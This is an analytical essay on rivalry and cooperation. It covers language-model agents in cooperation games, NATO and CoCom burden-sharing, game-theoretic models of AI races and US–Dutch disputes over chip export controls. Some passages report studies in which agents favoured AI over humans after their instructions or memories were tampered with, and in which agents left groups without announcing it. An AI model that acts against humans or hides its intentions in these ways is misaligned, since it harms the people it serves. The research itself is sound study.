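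Bauer and colleagues found some evidence that war mainly strengthens cooperation within a person's own group, and they warn that closer communities do not necessarily make a wider peace more likely. Beekman and colleagues' laboratory contest is consistent with that warning: players gave less to a valuable shared pool when they had to share it with former opponents. But a few rounds of competition for money are a poor substitute for a civil war, and sharing a small sum with a neighbour is weak evidence of whether a person would support another war.

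## Simulated groups of AI agents

Researchers now run some of these games with AI agents instead of volunteers. The agents are large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A program gives a model the rules and a record of earlier rounds, asks it for a choice, and adds that choice to the record. Some researchers use these agents as stand-ins for people because the agents are cheap to run and violence in a simulated conflict hurts nobody. Others want to know how AI agents will treat each other when companies use them in teams.

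### Two teams in a tournament

*Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) tested Efferson and colleagues' theory that repeated dealings and competition between groups sustain cooperation better together than either does alone. Six agents played prisoner's dilemmas in pairs. In each round, each agent earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 point if neither did. If only one cooperated, it earned nothing and the other earned 5. Tonini and Galke called the choices "action a" and "action b" so that the wording would not encourage cooperation.

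In the first condition, there were no teams, and every agent played every other agent. In the second, the agents formed two teams of three and played only against the other team. The third condition also had two teams, but agents played their teammates as well as their opponents. Tonini and Galke ran each condition five times with each of three small models, using the same model for all six agents in a run. The table shows how often the agents cooperated.

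| Model | Repetition only | Competition only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated most in the combined condition, mainly because they cooperated with their teammates. Tonini and Galke conclude that pressure from a rival team encourages cooperation within teams. Cogito did not fit the pattern, but it also did worst on questions about the rules and the state of the game, so it may not have understood the game.

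### What the instructions changed

Tonini and Galke varied the agents' goals as well as their opponents. They told agents in the repetition condition to get the highest personal score, and agents in the competition condition to get the highest group score, which was the sum of the members' points. Agents in the combined condition had both goals.

| Opponent | Team's points if the agent cooperates | Team's points if it does not |
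|---|---|---|
| Teammate who cooperates | 6 | 5 |
| Teammate who does not | 5 | 2 |
| Outsider who cooperates | 3 | 5 |
| Outsider who does not | 0 | 1 |

An agent that wants the most points for its team in each round should always cooperate with teammates and never with outsiders. In the combined condition, each agent had two teammates and three opponents, so an agent following this strategy would cooperate in 40% of its matches. Qwen3's 32% and Phi-4's 43% are not far from that, though the comparison is rough because agents also had a personal goal and could end matches early. But the reason to cooperate with teammates comes entirely from the instruction to maximise the team's score, and would be just as strong without a rival team.

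The same instruction could explain why agents also cooperated more on their first move, before they knew whom they were playing. Two in five of these unknown players were teammates, which gave an agent with a team goal some reason to cooperate. Tonini and Galke instead see the increase as a sign that competition makes agents friendlier to strangers. For Qwen3, first-move cooperation was 27% with repetition only and 39% in the combined condition. For Phi-4, it was 29% and 43%. With five runs per condition, these differences are uncertain.

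The competition condition does not help separate these explanations, because agents in it never played a teammate. A better test would give two sets of agents the same team goal but give only one set a rival. Bornstein and Ben-Yossef's experiment with students came close by keeping the personal cost of contributing the same with and without an opposing team.

Tonini, Galke and two colleagues later showed that changing agents' goals can lead them to share resources even without a rival group. In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), five small models used energy to generate text and earned it by answering exam questions. An agent that ran out of energy stopped playing until another agent donated some. Over 30 rounds, agents with the goal of maximising their own energy never donated. When the goal was to maximise everyone's combined energy, donations made up 29% of one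 model's actions and between 3% and 13% of three others'.

These donations mostly revived the two largest models, which used far more energy than they earned. The most generous model had always lasted all 30 rounds when it looked after itself, but it averaged only 24 when it helped the others. The shared goal was not enough to produce donations. When Hansen and colleagues charged large and small models energy at the same rate for generating text, no agent ran out and none donated. In another version, agents could use a little energy to sabotage a question so that nobody earned anything from it, but they did so only four times in all.

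Newer commercial models also respond strongly to a stated goal. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had six copies of a model play a game in which each starts with 40 units and can contribute to a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool ends with less than 120 units, a catastrophe may wipe out whatever the players have kept. Huynh and colleagues varied the risk of catastrophe from zero, where every unit contributed is wasted, to certainty. The table shows the average contribution per agent at zero risk under three sets of instructions.

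| Model | Original wording | Neutral wording | Neutral wording, and only own payoff matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

For three of the five models, one statement about the goal removed most or all wasted contributions. Grok 4.20 kept paying in nearly everything, so obedience does not explain all of the behaviour either. Separately, Huynh and colleagues asked the models whether paying in or keeping the money would earn more at different levels of risk. Three models mostly answered correctly but still paid in almost the same amount at low and high risk.

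Tonini and Galke's result is therefore weak evidence about how people react to rivals, and it may also be weak evidence about how AI agents do. It does suggest that agents treat their teammates differently depending on whether their instructions mention the team's success. This is useful to know because the companies that deploy agents write those instructions.

### Labels, history and attacks

People often favour members of their own group even when the groups are arbitrary, and several studies have reported the same of language models. To find out why, Chen tested fifteen OpenAI models and three versions of Anthropic's Claude in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026). In the basic design, Chen split eight agents into two groups with meaningless names, such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between a teammate and an outsider. Each agent then made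 a series of separate decisions, in which Chen could hide the group names or the record of earlier rounds.

The group name mattered most when models could not keep any points for themselves, so favouring teammates took nothing from their own total. Under this condition, the name alone made GPT-4.1-mini give teammates about 6 points more than outsiders. When it could keep points, this effect fell to about 2 points, and the record of earlier rounds added nearly 4. Most of the other models followed a similar pattern. However, points are of no use to a language model, so keeping them is a much weaker incentive than money is for a person.

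Chen then replaced the real record with invented ones. The table shows how many more points agents gave to the teammate than to the outsider in five of the models.

| Model | Each group had favoured itself | Everyone had shared equally | Own group had favoured outsiders | Groups had favoured themselves, but this teammate was stingy and this outsider generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
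| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

The agents mostly did what they had seen their group do, even when that meant favouring outsiders. The stronger models also rewarded a generous outsider over a stingy teammate. Chen concludes that the agents conform to their group's behaviour and have no lasting attachment to the group. They may also just be extending the pattern in the record, since language models learn by predicting how a text continues. But they are not merely repeating their own choices, since GPT-6 Astra showed almost no favouritism after seeing only its own past favouritism, but a 5-point difference after seeing only other agents' favouritism.

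The first few rounds are therefore very important. When the agents created their own history, GPT-6 Astra split the points equally from the start, got equal splits in return, and almost never took sides. The wording of the instructions also matters, especially for weaker models. Rewriting them in plain prose eliminated the effect of history on GPT-4.1-mini.

Chen also tested whether an attack brings a group together, which is the closest any of these studies comes to the main question about rivalry. For five rounds, the record showed the other group excluding, blaming and robbing the agent's group. This had no general effect on favouritism across the fifteen OpenAI models, though it increased favouritism by 2.4 points in GPT-4o and reduced it by 2.0 in GPT-5.1.

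Many agents left their group when they could do so by giving up 3 of their 10 points and there was a neutral third group to join. All the agents running on GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-6 Astra left, as did between 30% and 72% of those on several other models. When asked, agents on some of these models had never said they intended to leave. An outside threat may therefore keep agents in a group only while they have nowhere better to go. Many human defenders also left the attacker-defender contest when they could do so by giving up little.

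### Humans as the other group

If agents favour their own group, they might favour other AI agents over people. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, tested this with 64 agents running on GPT-4o-mini. Each agent chose one of 13 ways to divide points between two others. In one version, the middle option gave both recipients 12 points. When both groups consisted of AI agents, the average choice was close to an option that gave the teammate 15 points and the outsider 9. When the agents learned that everyone in the other group was human, the average choice was almost exactly the middle option.

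The title is therefore more alarming than the main result. The bias against humans appeared only after Wang and colleagues tampered with the agents' instructions or memories to make them doubt that the humans were real. The agents also could not keep points, so the experiment may exaggerate their favouritism. In Chen's experiments with the same model, the effect of a group name fell from 2.7 points to 1.5 when the model could keep points.

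Reliance on labels could still cause problems in working teams. In *Truth or Tribe* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents with invented personalities first answered a question correctly and then heard two different wrong answers. They were more likely to adopt a wrong answer if it came from an agent with a similar personality. The bias almost disappeared when Lei and colleagues removed the personality descriptions, and telling agents to ignore identity also reduced it.

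*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that agents cooperated less when they could see each other's model family. Tests with deliberately wrong labels showed that the label caused the effect, so hiding it would probably prevent the problem. But in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), telling agents how similarly another agent makes decisions could induce them to cooperate, although models differed drastically in how they used the information.

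### Competition for survival or resources

Competition can also change a population by determining which agents survive, as in Efferson and colleagues' simulations. Huynh and colleagues used their results to model what would happen if agents copied whichever model earned more. In a single group of six, copying favoured the model that contributed least. When the risk of catastrophe was 90%, groups selected this way reached their target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for models chosen at random.

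Competition between groups can counteract selfishness within them, at least when the groups are small. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) found that selection between groups of four partly restored cooperation in a public goods game and a shared-resource game, but not in a game about avoiding a catastrophe. In groups of 64, selfish strategies took over in all three games.

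In other simulations, agents start without teams, and researchers observe whether groups form. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, had agents repeatedly decide whether to request a unit of a limited resource. They report that the agents formed "tribes" and often used the resource less efficiently than if they had flipped coins. A follow-up, *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), used GPT-2 and other models far weaker than current ones. In one run, seven agents started as a single tribe and split within about 50 rounds, but the split largely followed their initial dispositions. The follow-up is weak evidence that current agents would form rival groups on their own.

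### Agents as stand-ins for people

*Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated town of 25 agents with their own jobs, personalities and memories. The researchers divided the agents into two arbitrary groups and ran the town for three simulated days, 40 times in all. In some runs, agents were repeatedly told that they felt the other group threatened their safety and resources, their values and traditions, or both.

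The threat to safety and resources affected hostile actions about twice as strongly as the threat to values. Adding the threat to values made little difference if the other threat was already present. Hostility was lower after friendly or neutral contact between the groups. Abdurahman and colleagues found a similar pattern in 160 further runs, in which they also varied the groups' sizes and how far apart the groups lived.

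The simulation lets researchers study questions they could not study with people, because it would be unethical to make real townspeople fear each other in this way. But the agents received constant reminders that they felt threatened, rather than discovering a threat and deciding how to respond, so the results may largely reflect how a language model writes a character with those feelings. In Chen's experiments, agents saw the other group attack but received no such reminders, and most models did not become more loyal. The two studies measured different behaviour, however, so they do not directly contradict each other.

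The choice of model also affected how much conflict the simulation could produce. Abdurahman and colleagues used a model from the French company Mistral because GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 suppressed hostility or refused to produce it. Refusals can distort milder experiments too. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), an OpenAI model refused to divide points between members of two groups in 24% of cases in one condition, but in about 2% when the researchers gave it a personality.

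Differences between models can be much larger than the effects researchers hope to study. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models and found a 48-fold difference in how often they cooperated. Four of Anthropic's models cooperated about 70% of the time, and two small OpenAI models cooperated between 1.5% and 6.3% of the time. People cooperate about 37% of the time in similar one-off games. In *CoopEval* (2026), no model cooperated in the basic games. But *Not a Monolith* (2026) found that models from four Chinese developers tended to cooperate in repeated games, though the developers' models differed significantly from each other. Models that reason at length before answering may be more selfish. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), they became free riders in public goods games.

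A model might cooperate about as often as people do, but for different reasons. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared agents with people who had played a repeated game with their neighbours in a network. The agents reproduced the overall course of cooperation but did not respond to their neighbours' choices as people did. This is a serious problem for research on rivalry, where the same rise in contributions could come from loyalty, fear, a target or a change in payoffs. Simulations can help researchers choose which of these explanations to test and design the experiment, but researchers still need human participants to find out which one is true of people.

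## From groups of people to alliances of states

The members of an alliance are governments, and experiments with students or AI agents cannot show how governments treat their allies. Officials spend public money instead of their own, have to satisfy voters or a ruling party, and know who their allies are. Economists and historians have separate evidence on whether allies free-ride and whether a common enemy reduces free riding.

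### Why large allies pay more

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, treat defence as a public good that allies provide for each other. An army that deters a common enemy protects every member, whoever pays for it, so each government has a reason to leave the spending to its allies.

Their example has two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Suppose a unit of defence costs 12. If the allies already have *D* units between them, one more is worth 20 − *D* to Little Atlantis and twice as much, 40 − 2*D*, to Big Atlantis. Alone, Little Atlantis would buy 8 units and Big Atlantis 14. In an alliance, Big Atlantis still buys 14. Another unit is then worth only 6 to Little Atlantis, so it buys none. The alliance also ends up with too little defence, because the two countries together would gain from buying 16 units.

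Free riding is less extreme in practice, because a country that gets free protection has more money left and may spend some of it on defence. But Olson and Zeckhauser expected large allies to spend a larger share of their income on defence than small ones. In 1964, the United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence and Luxembourg 1.7%. Across 14 members of NATO, the Western military alliance, the rank correlation between economic size and the share spent on defence was 0.49. Portugal, at 7.7%, was an exception, but it was also fighting an independence movement in Angola, which was no concern of the alliance.

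The pattern reversed for shared infrastructure, such as pipelines and supply depots, where NATO members negotiated in advance what percentage of the cost each would pay. The table gives shares of the 14 members' totals, calculated from Olson and Zeckhauser's figures for 1960.

| Country | Income | Military spending | Infrastructure costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 63% | 74% | 37% |
| Germany | 8% | 4% | 14% |
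| Belgium | 1.4% | 0.7% | 4.4% |
| Norway | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.2% |

When countries split costs by fixed percentages, one that pays 2% of the bill for another pipeline also benefits from the other 98%, so it has less reason to withhold its share. The comparison is imperfect because the infrastructure was in continental Europe and the host countries eventually owned it.

Later data fit the theory less well. Most of the smaller allies free rode between 1956 and 1988, but the smallest did so no more than the others. In *NATO Burden Sharing 1999–2010*, Sandler and Shimizu found almost no evidence that rich allies carried the burden of poor ones from 1999 to 2009, but they found some for 2010. Free riding among allies therefore seems common, but a country's size does not reliably predict whether it will free ride.

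Olson and Zeckhauser argued for one exception: in an all-out war or a time of extreme insecurity, a country might not cut its own defence at all when its allies provide more. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while the United States mobilised. On this account, an enemy can end free riding only if the danger is severe enough to take priority over other uses of the money.

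### A committee against a common rival

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) shows how allies behaved when cooperating meant refusing to sell things. The United States and its allies set it up in 1949 to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. Its members eventually included Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. They met in Paris, kept their lists of restricted goods secret and decided unanimously, but no treaty bound them to comply.

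The embargo lists grew and shrank with the conflict. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study by the US Office of Technology Assessment, reproduces estimates that the number of embargoed items rose from 86 in November 1949 to 270 two years later, during the Korean War. After the fighting stopped, the number fell to 170 by August 1954 and 118 by July 1958.

American economic leverage, as well as fear of the Soviet Union, gave countries a reason to cooperate. According to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, this leverage created CoCom and held it together in its early years. In 1949, the United States gave Western Europe about $6.3 billion in aid, more than three times the value of Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe. By 1955, that trade was worth more than the aid. The United States also threatened to stop aid to countries that sold restricted goods, but never did. American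 aid and the sense of danger both declined in the 1950s, so it is impossible to tell from the shrinking lists which mattered more.

Members could ask for exceptions, and they did so freely in the 1970s, when relations with the Soviet Union improved. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. Members rejected only 31 of the 1,087 requests they considered in 1977, and the United States objected to 30 of those 31. Yet the United States, which wanted the strictest controls, made nearly half of the successful requests in 1978. It led the world in computers, the goods for which companies most often wanted exceptions.

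### How members cheated

The best-known violation began in 1981, when the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian company Kongsberg agreed to sell the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, describes how the companies got export licences by falsely declaring that the milling machines could move along two axes, not nine, and were going to a civilian plant. The Soviet Union bought four machines, and the model it wanted cost $4 million to $5 million. A Pentagon official estimated that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion to regain its advantage in tracking submarines. If that estimate is even roughly right, the damage was more than a thousand times the value of the sale, but the sellers bore almost none of it.

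Toshiba had turned down earlier Soviet requests, but Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, report that it changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling the Soviets similar equipment. It resembled the conditional cooperators in public goods experiments, who give less when others give less. An embargo is especially vulnerable to such behaviour because a buyer needs only one willing seller, so a single member can undo it, as in a weakest-link contest.

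CoCom could not punish anyone. Japan and Norway acted only after the sale came to light. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trading with 14 Soviet-bloc countries for a year, and Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company. Wrubel reports that the United States had overlooked earlier violations by its allies for fear of breaking up the committee. Players in laboratory contests punish teammates who hold back, but a government that needs an ally for other reasons may decide that punishing it would do too much harm.

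### When the threat grew, and when it faded

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 at first tightened cooperation among the allies. According to the US National Academies, they agreed to stop allowing exceptions for embargoed exports to the Soviet Union, and in 1981 they decided to hold CoCom's first ministerial meeting in 25 years.

But the same rise in tension soon divided them. After Poland declared martial law in December 1981, the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet pipeline project. European governments supported the project and told their companies to ignore the embargo and fulfil their contracts. As Lind and Mastanduno explain, the United States had become more alarmed about the Soviet Union, but its allies still tended to put trade first. A growing threat can therefore split an alliance if one member feels it much more strongly than the others.

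CoCom closed soon after the Cold War ended. According to its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, the decision to end it came in November 1993 and it closed on 31 March 1994. Former members kept controls at their own discretion until 33 countries, including Russia, founded Wassenaar in 1996. Wassenaar's members share lists and information, but each decides for itself what to export. The Arms Control Association notes that members of such bodies have found it harder since the Cold War to agree on which countries to target.

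The loss of an enemy does not fully explain why CoCom closed, because NATO had the same enemy and survived. Lipson (1999), in *The Reincarnation of CoCom*, gives other reasons. Members worried about their companies' competitiveness, thought the controls were hindering market reforms in former communist countries, and felt that the United States dominated the committee. Lipson also compares broader theories, in which states cooperate on export controls because they share a threat, because a powerful state bribes or forces them, because they gain from having an institution, or because they hold common norms. He finds that security concerns were not the main motive for many members of the new arrangement. Laboratory experiments usually isolate the effect of a rival, whereas in CoCom all of these influences were present at once.

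Lind and Mastanduno expect an embargo on China to be harder to sustain than the one on the Soviet bloc. Trade with the Soviet bloc made up at most a tenth of CoCom members' trade, but China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The United States also sees China as a greater threat than the Netherlands or Germany does. Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein are more hopeful in WorldECR, where they argue that allies have changed their export control laws together in response to a major authoritarian power for the first time since the Cold War. However, Russia's invasion of Ukraine prompted those changes, so they are evidence that a nearby war can move European governments. A more distant technological rival could have a much weaker effect.

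### The race to build AI first

Cooperation inside an alliance may also affect how safely its members build AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. The result is a success with probability equal to that team's *s*, and a disaster otherwise.

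Each team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, whichever team causes it. Here *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose *n* teams compete and none knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *d* raises its chance of winning by *d*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *e* × *s*, so the expected gain is *d* × *e* × *s*/*μ*. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added *d* to the risk of disaster, an expected loss of *d*/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when

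*s* = *μ*/(*e* × *n*)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − *s*. It therefore depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity, and halving one while doubling the other changes nothing.

The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to four teams that merge into two blocs, with *μ* set at 0.6.

| What teams know about capabilities | Four teams, enmity 0.5 | Two blocs, enmity 0.5 | Two blocs, enmity 1 |
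|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 40% | 70% |
| Only their own | 81% | 73% | 80% |
| Everyone's | 76% | 60% | 80% |

Merging lowers the risk of disaster in every row of the table if enmity stays the same. If enmity doubles, all or nearly all of the benefit disappears, and when everyone's capabilities are known, two hostile blocs are more dangerous than the original four teams. Merging can also raise the risk without any added enmity. This can happen when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. The weak teams then take the risks, and they are more likely to win when they face fewer competitors.

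These figures apply only if each bloc acts as one team. If an alliance's companies still race each other, the alliance has not reduced the number of teams, even if its governments agree on everything.

Knowing rivals' capabilities can make a race more or less safe. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when everyone's capabilities are known, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.4 if enmity is 0.5 and 0.2 if enmity is 1. The closest races are therefore the most dangerous. But they also note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements. In Goren and Bornstein's experiment, teams made peace only because each could see when the other had stopped contributing. Rivals might be safest if they could check each other's precautions without learning how close the race was,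 though in practice the same inspection could reveal both.

### What newer models add

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) assumes that a country's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A country that slows down to improve safety therefore always loses security if its rival keeps going, and both end up with less safety than would be best for the world. This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption, because the measure of security leaves out the harm a disaster would cause.

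Including the risk of disaster can change the game. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that can race or accept a moratorium. A country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if it loses safely, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A country that races has a 0.85 probability of doing so safely. In a simplified case with two equally matched countries, a country that races alone is certain to win, and any race has a 15% chance of ending in a disaster that gives both countries 0.

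| What a country does | Its payoff if *W* is 0.2 | Its payoff if *W* is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses, and so does its rival | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Races while its rival pauses | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Races, and so does its rival | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Pauses while its rival races | 0.68 | 0.34 |

With the smaller advantage, each country prefers to pause if the other does, so they are in an assurance game and trust could be enough to prevent a race. With the larger one, each does better by racing whatever the other does, which makes it a prisoner's dilemma that trust cannot solve. The dividing line is an advantage of 0.3. Leaders who come to believe that the winner will dominate the loser could therefore turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, even if the technology has not changed.

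If one side is ahead, it may be enough for that side alone to pause. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms whose danger depends on how far the more advanced one has moved beyond a safety threshold, which rises at a steady rate. Under the strategy it calls the pacing profile, the follower always races, while the leader races to a chosen distance above the threshold and then pauses until either the threshold or the follower catches up. The follower can race because it adds nothing to the danger until it takes the lead. But the leader gives up profit by letting the follower catch up, and a government that fears its rival may refuse to let it catch up. The model also gives firms no way to make the threshold rise faster through safety research.

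Who bears the risk also matters. In the game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), each company earns 1.0 a round if both develop AI safely and 2.0 if neither does, and the company that makes more progress wins a prize of 100. Unsafe choices add to a risk that only the company making them bears. This gives each company a selfish reason to be careful, but a catastrophe that crossed borders would also hurt people who had taken every precaution.

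Each of these models either has two main players or treats every player alike. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes a symmetric race between the United States and China, but acknowledges that companies and smaller countries may be players too.

### Which game the United States and China are playing

No single laboratory game fits the rivalry, because an AI bloc makes several kinds of effort at once.

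| What members of a bloc do | Who pays | Who gains or loses | Closest game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build more capable AI | Companies and governments in the bloc | Users gain, the rival loses ground, and everyone may face more risk | Productive game with a prize |
| Refuse to sell chips to the rival | Companies that lose sales | The bloc gains and the rival loses | Intergroup prisoner's dilemma |
| Steal technology or guard against theft | Whoever attacks or defends | One side gains what the other loses | Attacker-defender contest |
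| Publish safety research | Whoever does the research | Everyone who can use it | Global pool in a nested game |
| Test longer before release | The developer | Everyone, if it prevents a catastrophe that crosses borders | Global pool, with a lower chance of the prize |

Loyalty to the bloc should therefore give members a reason to build capability faster and restrict exports, but only a weak reason to take safety precautions that protect the other side equally. The nested game with a prize for local contributions, analyzed earlier, comes closest to modeling the whole problem.

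Governments may have no equivalent of the second pool in Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv's experiment, which let players help their own group without harming the other. The same chips and models can make a country richer and strengthen its armed forces, so its rival may see a threat that the country did not intend.

Three other differences limit any comparison with the laboratory:

- **A handful of people make the main decisions.** They can talk to each other, watch for cheating and bargain over many issues at once, which should make cooperation easier than among anonymous players. But one leader's mistake or ambition can also decide the outcome, whereas an experiment averages over hundreds of people. In Heine and Riedl's contests, groups with leaders mostly spent more than groups without.
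- **Companies cross the boundary between the blocs.** Players in the experiments belonged to one group. A chipmaker can have its headquarters in one bloc and its best customers in the other, so its loyalty to the bloc costs it revenue.
- **Members are very unequal.** The United States can threaten foreign companies that use American technology, and no player in a group of four equals has that kind of power over teammates. If an ally complies because of such a threat, its compliance says little about whether rivalry has made it more cooperative.

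### Predictions that could fail

The experiments, the alliance data and the race models together suggest five predictions about the AI rivalry. Each applies only if other influences stay roughly the same.

| Prediction | Main reason for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Allies restrict sales to the rival more when they feel threatened themselves | The quarrels inside CoCom | Allies that see little danger accept equally costly restrictions without pressure or compensation |
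| The largest member pays more than its share of a bloc's common costs, unless members fix their shares in advance | Olson and Zeckhauser's theory | Small members spend as large a share of their income as the largest one, with no agreement on shares and no private benefit |
| Growing rivalry raises spending on capability more than spending on safety that also protects the other bloc | The nested games | Shared safety work grows at least as fast as capability spending while rivalry intensifies |
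| Leading developers take fewer precautions when a rival is close behind | Armstrong and colleagues' model | Leaders test just as thoroughly when their lead is small as when it is large |
| Merging projects inside a bloc makes the race safer only if hostility between the blocs does not rise much | The same model | Projects merge, hostility rises sharply, and developers still take clearly more precautions than before |

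Two of the models give different predictions for close races. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, developers who know they are exactly level take no precautions. Under the pacing profile in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two level firms both pause unless they have gone too far beyond the safety threshold. If evenly matched developers slowed down together, that would be evidence that they had escaped the race Armstrong and colleagues describe.

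## Cooperation inside the American and Chinese AI blocs

In 2026, dozens of governments joined American or Chinese partnerships on AI, but most of these partnerships committed them to little. The United States met more resistance when it asked for something that would cost an ally's companies a lot of money. Rivalry probably helped both blocs form, though pressure, profit and the hope of cheap technology explain much of what their members did.

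Bornstein and Ben-Yossef used a single-group game for comparison, but nobody can observe the governments in these blocs without a rival bloc. The most convincing evidence of cooperation would be a member giving up something valuable for its bloc without being forced or paid to. Signing a non-binding declaration or obeying an export ban under threat is much weaker evidence.

### Who gives up sales to China

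The United States has asked its allies to stop supplying China with the machines that make advanced chips, one of the costliest requests it has made of them. It introduced sweeping restrictions of its own in late 2022 and has since tried to get the Netherlands and Japan to match them. *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* reports that this effort has had "some success".

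The allies' rules still have a large gap. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that American toolmakers are not allowed to service machines in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, while the Dutch company ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron can still service machines there, even ones their governments would no longer let them sell.

The MATCH Act would close the gap. Members of both parties introduced the bill in the House of Representatives on 2 April 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *US Lawmakers Propose Crackdown on Chip Tool Sales to China*, 2026). Allies would have 150 days to show progress towards matching American rules, after which the United States would apply its own controls to their companies. The office of Sen. Ricketts, a Republican supporter of the bill, argues that allied companies are filling orders that American companies have to refuse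 (Office of Sen. Ricketts, 2026).

As with CoCom's embargo, one seller can undo the others' restraint. If a Japanese company takes an order that an American company turned down, China still gets the machine, and the American company has lost the sale for nothing.

Commercial interests are also involved. American toolmakers have complained that the current rules favour their foreign competitors, and the *MATCH Act* (Office of Rep. Goodlander, 2026) lists a level playing field among its aims. These companies would want their competitors to face the same restrictions even if they had no opinion about China.

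ASML would bear much of the cost. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. A narrower version of the bill would still stop foreign companies from selling to factories run by the Chinese chipmakers CXMT, YMTC and SMIC if those factories cannot receive American tools. Companies would need licences to service machines there, but officials would no longer refuse them as a matter of policy.

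The Dutch government has objected for months to the US bill to curb ASML's sales. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, raised the bill with officials and members of Congress in Washington in June (van Gerven, *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*, 2026). In November, the government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). Sjoerdsma then told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might lose all its business in China (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). The government has also raised its objections in Brussels (DutchReview, *Dutch cabinet goes all in to block US law that threatens ASML*).

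The Netherlands cooperates to some extent by stopping ASML from selling some machines to China. But the United States has pressed for these controls since 2022, so they may result more from American influence than from Dutch fears about China. The dispute resembles those inside CoCom, where the United States usually wanted stricter controls than its allies did.

CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* notes that the bill mainly targets Dutch and Japanese suppliers. The dispute therefore provides little evidence about South Korea or Taiwan. Both make advanced chips and have supported a broader American partnership, though Taiwan did so only in a separate statement.

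### Pax Silica and the export programme

That partnership is Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, critical minerals and other things AI depends on. It began with a non-binding declaration. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that ten new partners joined around the time of a summit in Washington in late June, bringing the total to 24.

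The Netherlands was one of the ten, and it joined within days of Sjoerdsma's visit to Washington to object to the MATCH Act. It supported the bloc when this took little sacrifice but resisted larger sacrifices. A government could well behave this way if it valued the bloc somewhat, but not enough to risk its most important technology company.

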